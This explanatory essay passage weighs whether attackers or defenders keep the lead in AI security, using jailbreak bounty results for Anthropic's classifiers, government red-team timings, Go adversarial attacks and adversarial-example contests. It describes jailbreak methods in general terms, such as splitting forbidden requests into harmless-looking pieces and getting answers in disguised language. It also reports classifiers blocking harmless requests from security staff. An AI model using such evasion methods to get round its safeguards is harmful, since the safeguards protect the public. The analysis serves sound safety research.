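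More importantly, no live attacker took part in the AI Cyber Challenge, so nobody studied the patches and tried to get around them. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had automated systems attack each other as well as defend themselves. The AI Cyber Challenge's scoring also favoured repair, with up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for proof of a flaw. The contest shows that automated repair had become fast and cheap by 2025, but not whether defenders would have kept ahead of an attacker with the same tools.

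### Four versions of a classifier

Anthropic's contests over its own safeguards did have live attackers, and the company could respond between rounds. The safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and block. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get answers to most or all forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

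In the first challenge in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded prototype answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, though the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

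Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, just as the defenses in the SaTML contest were fixed. An automatic grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. But the scoring made the defense look better than it was in one respect. Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

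Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports that the company moved its testers to a new invitation-only program on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Attackers found two general ways around the older design. They could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in disguised language that a filter reading only the answer could not interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a classifier that reads each answer together with the question.

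This worked better but cost 50% more to run. The next version screened all traffic with a cheap classifier and passed about a tenth of it to an expensive one. The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. This partly answers Willison's objection.

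| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The trend favours defense, but the counts are small. If the final version had been exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, where the first version's rate would have produced about 19, so some of the improvement is probably real. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which they weren't, since people build on what they have already tried.)

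The hours attackers needed show no such steady trend. Four attacks on the first version got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours on average, and the only such attack on the second took 100. Serious flaws in the third version took 33 hours on average to find, and the only one in the fourth took 30. Nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from the third or fourth version. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the third, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

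The reduction in computing is much clearer than the gain in robustness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests in a month of testing on real traffic. Successful attacks can also make the model less capable. Two disguised attacks of the kind that beat the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

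### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Developers' own contests are hard to compare with one another. The time experts at the UK AI Security Institute take to find a universal jailbreak is closer to a common measure, because the institute, a government body, tests models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On questions about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to find one in the first model and over 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

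The 40-fold increase compares just two models. The 10-minute attack used a jailbreak that was already public, so part of the difference is that a known flaw had not been fixed. Progress was also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, describes testing that took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

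More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. That fits the defenders' argument, since they control their own effort, but it also means nobody should expect gains without that effort.

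Figures from 2026 don't continue the steep rise. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring the Institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to a summary by Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's July account of testing GPT-5.6 says the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive inside access that an ordinary user would lack.

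Six hours in 2026 may still reflect a stronger defense than seven hours in 2025, because each figure comes from testing that year's defense against that year's experts, and the experts improve too. The Star describes the team using a custom program that sends a model thousands of automated prompts. The two figures also concern different subjects, hacking and biology.

The cost of jailbreaking a model varies widely between developers. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for its July ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, but found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. An attacker who only needs some capable model can choose the one that costs least to jailbreak.

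### Whether a higher price counts as safety

Critics can accept these numbers and still object that making an attack more expensive doesn't prevent it. A criminal group expecting a large ransom can justify spending $14,000. The work of finding a jailbreak may also need to be done only once. The first person to find it needs the seven hours, but anyone who reads about it afterwards may need only ten minutes, as the Institute's experts did with the published one.

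The restriction of Claude Fable 5 shows how much a single jailbreak can matter. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it within days because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic had to fix the problem before the model returned worldwide on July 1. Even a very low average attack success rate would have been little help in arguing against the restriction.

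One answer is that making models harder to misuse gives defenders time. The Institute calls this an "adaptation buffer", a period in which the most capable models are hard to misuse and cheaper models can't yet do the same things. The buffer is temporary by design, and it helps only if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new threats.

The number of attempts a defense requires also matters more when failed attempts carry a risk. They carried none in the email contest, but suppose each attempt had a 1% chance of getting the attacker noticed and banned. The chance of staying unnoticed through n attempts would be 0.99^n, which is 41% after 89 attempts, the average for the text classifier, and 0.6% after 506, the average for the judge. Requiring about six times as many attempts would therefore cut the attacker's chance of staying unnoticed by a factor of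 more than 60. Anthropic's February 2025 report makes a similar point about monitoring users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. The calculation fails if attackers can practise on a private copy of the defense, or open a new account every few attempts.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and one of its four parts is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score on that part, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The other parts cover how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how much effort it takes to use. It seems sensible to treat the difficulty of obtaining a technique as only one component of risk, because that difficulty can disappear overnight if somebody publishes the method.

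Making attacks harder also hinders defenders. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The blocked requests include some from security staff trying to find flaws in their own code.

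## The case that neither side keeps its lead

People who think neither side keeps its lead accept much of the evidence for the other two views. They agree that attackers can break a finished defense and that defenders learn from break-ins, but they expect each gain to last only until the other side counters it.

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen made a similar argument in 1973. He observed that groups of organisms that had survived for a long time were no less likely to die out than younger groups, and proposed that this was because the species around them kept evolving too. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, which *Digital Red Queen* summarises as the idea that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness. The name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

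In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described such contests as arms races. Faster foxes catch the slower rabbits, so faster rabbits survive to breed, and then only the faster foxes eat well. Both species can get faster for many generations while the foxes catch no more rabbits than before.

Both sides improve in this kind of race. In game theory, the lead can also keep switching between sides without either one improving.

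### Winning in a circle

A payoff matrix shows what a player gains from each combination of moves. In this one for rock-paper-scissors, 1 is a win for the player who chose the row, −1 is a loss and 0 is a tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A program that learns by self-play trains against its own latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, if that version always plays rock, the program learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but none does better overall, because each move beats one move, loses to another and ties with itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, describes this problem as forgetting. A program may keep getting better at beating its current self while losing the ability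 to beat an older version.

A player can avoid the cycle by choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability. Wins and losses then cancel out on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Most games involve some skill and some circularity. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the two in games where both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. It defines φ(v, w) as the margin by which player v beats player w, such as v's chance of winning minus 50%, and proves that φ is always the sum of a skill part and a circular part. In the skill part, every player has a rating f, and the margin is the difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w). In the circular part, each player's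 margins average zero over all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors.

This made-up table shows how often the program in each row beats the one in each column.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 50% | 15% | 55% |
| Version 2 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Version 3 | 45% | 85% | 50% |

Each new version beats its predecessor 85% of the time, 35 points above an even 50%, but this win rate overstates how much skill improves. A program's rating is its average margin against all three versions, counting zero against itself, which gives −10 points for version 1, 0 for version 2 and +10 for version 3. Skill therefore accounts for only 10 of the 35 points, and the circular pattern of wins among the three versions accounts for the other 25. Skill alone would give version 3 a 20-point margin over version 1, but the circular pattern subtracts 25 points, so version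 3 loses to version 1 slightly more often than it wins.

A player's rating depends on which other players are included. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems outclassed may belong to a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. A contest with two or three rounds can mislead its organisers in the same way.

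Balduzzi and colleagues also compared four training methods on two games with strong circles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Self-play did worst in both games when they judged it by its final player. When they let it keep every version it had produced, it still came last in the other game, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the other methods. Self-play was therefore weak partly because it discarded old versions that were still useful.

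### Where the circles are widest

Circles may matter less as players get better. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of styles that beat one another in circles. The shape is widest at middling skill, where a player can do well by having the right style for a particular opponent, and it narrows towards the strongest play. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

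To measure the shape, they sort players into layers. They find the Nash equilibrium among all the players and put every player it includes in the top layer. Then they remove those players and repeat this with the rest. A player's layer indicates skill, and the number of players in a layer indicates how much circling happens at that level. They tried this on games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, using about 1,000 computer players for most games, including some players that were trying to lose. The middle layers had the most players.

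Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number. A fixed table then determines which player should win, and the other loses on purpose. If the wins assigned by the table form a circle, the strategies do too. Nobody would play Go this way, but the proof shows how long circles among weak strategies can be.

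Keeping a varied set of opponents can prevent players from endlessly cycling through the same strategies. In a simulation, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a group of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling, but groups above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all of the ordinary games.

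If security had this shape, attack and defense would trade places often at first, and skill would decide more of the results later. But people choose games like Go partly because practice helps them win, and security wasn't chosen that way. Colonel Blotto doesn't fit the shape, because its layers keep growing as play improves. A company that has to spread a limited budget over many systems, without knowing which one an attacker will try, seems to face a game more like Blotto than Go.

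### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and try to destroy each other's buildings. Most kinds of army have a counter, which has a counter of its own. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to make progress despite these cycles of counters.

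In a simplified test on one map, plain self-play produced a program with a high overall rating of 1,519, but it won only 46% of games on average against whichever past version was hardest to beat. Training against an even mix of all past versions raised that win rate to 69% but lowered the overall rating to 1,143. Splitting training equally between self-play and games against mostly difficult past versions did best on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%.

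The full league had 12 programs. All of them first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained at the same time in different roles.

Three of the players, one for each of the game's three races, were main agents, which were trained to beat everyone. They played against one another and against frozen copies of past players. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find flaws in them. An exploiter's trick was useful even if it would have failed against everyone else, because it exposed a weakness for the main agent to fix. Six league exploiters played against all the frozen players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

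Each program periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter could then return to its initial version, which imitated human players. This encouraged it to find a new trick instead of refining the old one. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

With so many players, choosing opponents evenly would waste most games on easy wins, so the main agents played more games against opponents they struggled to beat. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, and its share of the games is its weight divided by the total weight of all opponents. A higher p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents.

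Suppose a main agent beats 899 of 900 frozen players 95% of the time, but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is still 94.9%, which hardly reveals the flaw. Uniform selection would give the exploiter one game in 900. With p = 2, each player is instead weighted by the square of the agent's loss rate against it. Each ordinary player has a weight of 0.05², or 0.0025, and the exploiter has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. The weights add up to about 3.06, so the exploiter gets 26% of the games. Once the agent has learned to beat the exploiter 95% of the time, the exploiter's share drops to one game in 900.

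Adding main exploiters to the simplified test raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual rating scale, the full gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version trained without exploiters. The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

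The league also seems to have avoided cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, the Nash equilibrium among all its players consisted mostly of recent ones, and the main exploiters did worse over time as the main agents became harder to exploit. This is evidence against the strongest form of the view that neither side keeps its lead, since the league made lasting progress even in a game where many strategies beat each other in cycles. But it took a lot of computing, with 32 specialised chips running for 44 days to train each program.

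AlphaStar's rating doesn't show that it was hard to exploit. It played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games didn't directly test what opponents could do by playing it repeatedly. DeepMind quotes the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, who could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, and it was far better than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

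The adversary started from random play and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. Since a beginner would lose every game to KataGo, the adversary first trained against older, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

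The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious flaw. It lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often noticed the danger only one move before the capture. (Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because of the shape of the ring, which has nothing to do with strategies beating one another in a circle.)

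This adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When the unpatched version examined ten million positions per move, which could take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help.

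The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a circle. Wang and colleagues present this as a problem for Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that circles shrink near the top. If skill came in strict layers, with everyone in a higher layer beating everyone below, all the players in a circle would have to share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as an amateur.

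Czarnecki and colleagues could answer that their claim was about play near the very top, and that KataGo falls well short of perfect play. They had also warned that training can produce weak players that happen to beat a particular opponent. But the first answer makes their claim less reassuring, because it means a program can be far better than any human and still not be good enough for the circles to disappear.

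### Three defenses for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The ring adversary won almost no games after that. Wang and colleagues gave it about 50% more training against the new versions. The adversary still used a form of the ring attack, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

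*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was the developer's continued training on attack positions. The second was a nine-round contest in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design was causing the blind spot.

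| Defense | New adversary | Adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examines per move | Adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Stone gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | The contest's last attacker | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
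| Nine rounds | Newcomer | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The stone gift was a new kind of trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rules then stopped it from taking one back. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. The vision transformer had much less training than KataGo, which is why its adversary's share of computing is so high. The original ring adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games without retraining, so the older network design wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have a reason to explore such positions.

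The nine-round contest is the most useful for judging the neither-side view because both sides could respond. Its cross-play table shows the lead changing hands almost every time. New defenders that were allowed some search usually beat the attacker they had trained against and all earlier attackers. The next attacker usually beat that defender, though three of the nine attackers did relatively poorly. Attackers also kept beating older defenders. This looks like the foxes and rabbits, with real improvement on both sides, and very little like rock-paper-scissors.

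Hardening did create one cycle, though, in which each of three programs usually beats the next. The original KataGo beat the final hardened defender in 66% of games when both searched equally, the hardened defender beat the original ring adversary, and that adversary beat the original KataGo in 97% of games. Hardening made the defender more resistant to attack but worse at ordinary Go, so the best version to use depends on the opponent.

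Over the nine rounds of the Go contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so learning to stop an existing attack took much less computing than finding the next one. This complicates Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that the balance in Go favours attackers. The last attacker used only 26% as much computing as the defender, but the defender's total includes years of ordinary KataGo training.

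The new adversary's results also suggest a partial gain for defense. It won 81% of games when the hardened defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly gone on to beat the original KataGo at that depth. Like the break-in studies that favor attackers, this study ended after the attacker's turn, so it can't show what a tenth round of defense would have achieved.

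Humans can defend completely against these attacks. Amateurs who know about the ring attack can stop it almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring first, and they find the variations no harder. The defended programs had seen many examples but didn't generalise from one kind of ring to the next. The lead kept switching between attack and defense in these studies because of how the programs learned, not because of the rules of Go.

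### Programs that fight in shared memory

*Digital Red Queen*, a paper by researchers from MIT and the company Sakana AI, studies an arms race in as simple a setting as possible. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs share one memory and try to make each other crash.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and revised all the programs. The researchers didn't train it further during the experiment, so changes from round to round came from the search for better programs and from the growing list of opponents. In each round, the search kept a varied collection of programs, had the model modify one, tested the result and saved it if it was the best of its type. The researchers ran the process 96 times from different starting programs, and varied how many champions from earlier rounds each new program had to face.

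The first version of the experiment had one round, in which each program had to beat a single program written by a person. Of 294 human-written programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting specialists. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so most had learned to exploit one opponent.

With more rounds, the programs became more general. On average, later champions beat or tied a larger share of human-written programs they had never faced. One of the best beat or tied about 85% of them. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. It also slowed, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents.

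The researchers counted circles, which are sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Runs in which new programs faced up to ten past champions had 77% fewer circles than runs in which they faced only the latest one, but the programs became more general in both kinds of run. A series of champions can therefore contain some circles and still make progress, as one would expect from Balduzzi and colleagues' split between skill and circularity.

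This result supports having defenders test every new version against old attacks as well as recent ones. It can't show whether attack or defense gains more, because every Core War program both attacks and defends.

### Which of these games resemble security

StarCraft, Go and Core War give both players essentially the same task. Any strategy open to one player is open to the other, so the rules prevent either side from having a permanent advantage, and two perfect players would come out even over many games.

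Either attackers or defenders can keep a steady advantage even while both sides' tactics go in circles. Suppose a building has three doors and one guard. The burglar switches to an unguarded door, the guard moves there, and the burglar switches again, and this can go on forever. But if both choose doors at random, which is the best either can do, the burglar gets in two-thirds of the time. A second guard reduces this to one-third, so the size of the advantage depends on each side's resources.

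Balduzzi and colleagues exclude games with unequal roles from their theory, so their method of separating differences in skill from rock-paper-scissors cycles can't be applied directly to a table of results between attackers and defenders. Attack/defense hacking contests are closer to what the theory requires because every team both attacks and defends, unlike a bank and the criminals who attack it.

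Unequal roles don't prevent circling, however. Predators and prey have different tasks, and earlier experiments with evolving predator and prey robots mostly ended in circling. But when language models trained together to hide and catch flaws in code, late versions of each side mostly beat early versions of the other.

The Go attacks resemble security most closely, even though Go is a symmetric game. KataGo has to play well against everyone, while the adversary only has to find one weakness in KataGo. The adversary can also practise on a frozen copy, as an attacker can with downloaded software. But a Go program can't call for help or ban a suspicious opponent, and it can treat every opponent as a possible attacker while losing at most some playing strength.

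Excessive suspicion harms real defenders more than it does defenders in competitions. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, argues that each side has conflicting goals. Attackers want to get a forbidden answer without being detected, and defenders want to block attacks without refusing harmless requests, so a single win rate can't show how well either side balances its goals.

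The paper proposes measuring how much each side loses because of the other. Suppose attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unprotected model, but only 30% of the time after both sides have adapted. They have lost 60 percentage points. If the defender would handle 99% of requests correctly with only honest users, but handles 94% correctly under attack, it has lost 5 points. By this measure the attackers are under much more pressure, and the contest is unbalanced even if both scores have stopped changing.

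The two losses are probably not comparable, since a point may be worth far more to one side than to the other. Dawkins and Krebs observed that a rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so rabbits should face stronger selection to improve. In security, the stakes vary with the target. A failed jailbreak may cost an attacker a few cents, while a successful one may cost the defender almost nothing or force it to withdraw a product.

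## The case that the rules decide who wins

Contest results may mostly reflect the rules of the contests, though the views so far treat them as evidence about attack and defense. Attackers won against defenses that could not change, and defenders gained when they got a second turn. If the rules explain these results, changing who moves last, what each side knows or what counts as success may be enough to change the winner.

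One way to test whether the rules decide who wins is to rescore a single contest's results under a different rule. Comparing two contests is a weaker test, because the players, targets and dates usually differ along with the rules. Three contests have published enough data to be rescored.

### Average and worst-case scores in 2017

In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest for the NIPS machine-learning conference in which teams wrote programs to attack or defend image classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues accepted three kinds of entry. Untargeted attacks altered an image to make a classifier give it any wrong label, targeted attacks aimed for a specific wrong label, and defenses tried to label the altered images correctly. Teams could test their programs in three development rounds in August and September, but only the final on October 1 counted. The final had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and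 65 targeted attacks.

The organisers ran all the programs themselves. They gave each attack 5,000 secret images and a limit on how far it could change each pixel, which was 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a 255-step scale. They then ran every defense on every altered image. Attackers could not query the defenses, so they had to make images that would fool classifiers in general.

Write c(a, d) for the share of images that defense d labels correctly after attack a has altered them. The main scores were then:

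- defense d: the average of c(a, d) over all attacks
- untargeted attack a: the average of 1 − c(a, d) over all defenses

A targeted attack scored only when a defense output the attack's target label. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defense's worst-case score, the lowest value of c(a, d) over all attacks, but they did not use it in the ranking.

| Rank | Defense | Average score | Worst-case score |
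| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defense labelled 95.3% of images correctly on average, but only 11.8% against the attack that hurt it most. The 24th-place defense had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, so it would have won if the organisers had ranked defenses by that score.

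The raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards the ranking (the others failed to process every image). With that many attacks, a single very effective one barely changes a defense's average. Without the attack that hurt it most, the winner would have averaged 95.9% instead of 95.3%.

Which defense is better depends on who is attacking. Suppose some attackers choose at random from the 145 attacks, while the rest know which one works best against the defense they face. The 24th-placed defense does better than the winner once the well-informed attackers make up more than about 16% of the total.

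On average, the best untargeted attack fooled defenses on 78.2% of images, and the best defense was right 95.3% of the time. Both averages could be high because each covers every entry on the other side, including weak ones.

The worst-case scores also show the advantage of moving last. The attack with the best worst-case score fooled every defense on at least 34% of images, and the defense with the best worst-case score held every attack to at most 46%. If attackers had to commit first and defenders could then pick the best reply, the error rate would be 34%. If defenders had to commit first, it would be 46%. Reversing the order changes the error rate by 12 percentage points with the same programs.

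The time limit may have mattered too. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images, and four of the top five untargeted attacks used more than 420 seconds. The winning defense used 51, so a longer limit would probably have helped attackers more than defenders.

### The winning defense with full access

The winning team, from Tsinghua University, put a second neural network in front of the classifier to clean each image. They trained it on 20,000 images they had altered with known attacks. The goal was to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the original, not just to restore the original pixels, because small leftover changes to pixels can grow as they pass through a classifier.

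The team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reported much higher accuracy both against attackers with full access to the model and against those without it. But "full access" meant only that the attackers had a copy of the classifier. They did not know that a denoiser would clean the images first.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the method against attackers who did know. They treated the cleaner and the classifier as a single network and ran a standard, unmodified attack on it. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every attempt to force a chosen wrong label succeeded. They changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, the tightest of the contest's four limits. They used the code and trained models that the team had released, which may have differed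 from the contest entry.

Athalye and Carlini argue that a company can't rely on keeping its model secret, as the contest did, because an attacker may still know or guess what kind of defense the model uses. In their experience, defenses that fail against attackers with full access usually turn out to be weak against those without it too. The contest offers some support for this, since one attack had already cut the winner's accuracy to 11.8% without any access to the model.

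### Letting attackers query the defense

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge changed both the attackers' access and the scoring. Attackers could send 1,000 queries per image and see the label the defense returned, but not its confidence scores. Brendel and colleagues let teams submit new programs throughout the contest, from July to November, and tested them against the current top five opponents. They updated the top five twice, so both sides had some chance to respond to each other.

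The organisers measured how much an attack had to change an image to fool the defense, rather than counting errors. They built worst-case scoring into the ranking by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the top five attacks had found. A defense's score was the median of these changes over all images. If three attacks needed changes of size 2, 5 and 9 to fool a defense on some image, the image would count as 2, and the defense would get no credit for the larger changes the other two attacks needed.

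A different kind of defense won, one that trains the classifier on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which rewards the classifier both for labeling ordinary images correctly and for giving an altered image the same label as the original. A single setting controls the balance between the two. On average, the changes needed to fool this entry were 11.41% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

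The top three defenses in 2018 all trained on attacked images. The organisers' best baseline in 2017 also did, but it came 56th. This fits the idea that access and scoring decide which defense looks best. But training methods had improved by 2018, and the images were much smaller that year, so the rules can't explain the whole difference.

We can't tell from the two contests how much the queries helped attackers, because one measured accuracy and the other measured the size of a change. The gains are clearer within the 2018 contest, where the winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the strength of attacks with full access. The winning defenses were also slightly better than the baseline defenses against attacks with full access, although the rules did not require this.

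One rule imposed a limit on defenders that a real service could avoid. Every classifier had to judge each image separately, with no memory of earlier ones, and always give the same answer to the same image. The organisers wanted to stop defenses from memorising the original images, but the rule also kept defenses from detecting an attacker who sent hundreds of nearly identical images.

### Four success rates from the same matches

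In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 attack/defense matches, each 15 minutes long, on the training platform Hack The Box. Each match had two teams, for a total of 46 team entries, and each team had one agent attacking and another defending.

How much stronger defense looks than attack depends on what counts as a successful defense. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 entries (54.3%), while attacking agents got into the opponent's machine in 13 (28.3%). But a patch is of limited use if it stops the machine from doing its job, and defenders both patched a flaw and kept every service fully available in only 11 entries (23.9%). In 7 entries (15.2%), they did both and no intruder got in.

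Under a much more generous definition, the defender only has to keep intruders out, and defense succeeded in 33 entries, or 71.7%. The same matches therefore give defense a success rate from 15% to 72%, depending on what counts as success. The high figure partly reflects weak attacks, since many machines stayed safe without any patch.

Balassone and colleagues compared the rates of patching and break-ins using Fisher's exact test. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 1.9% of the time, so the difference is probably real. They treated the 46 entries as independent, although the two teams in a match shared the same kind of machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched something or neither did. A paired t-test, which compares the totals match by match, gives about 3% and leads to the same conclusion.

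Under the stricter definitions, the difference from the break-in rate was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to establish near-parity, which is how Balassone and colleagues describe this result. For the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 30-point lead for attackers to a 4-point lead for defenders, so the results are compatible with either equal ability or a large advantage for attackers.

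The set-up favoured defenders in some ways. They started with full administrator access to their own machines, while attackers had only a network address. That is realistic, but the fifteen-minute limit is less so. A serious break-in often takes several steps, and only one team in the study gained full control of an opponent's machine. Defenders also had very little time to test repairs, so a longer match might have raised both rates.

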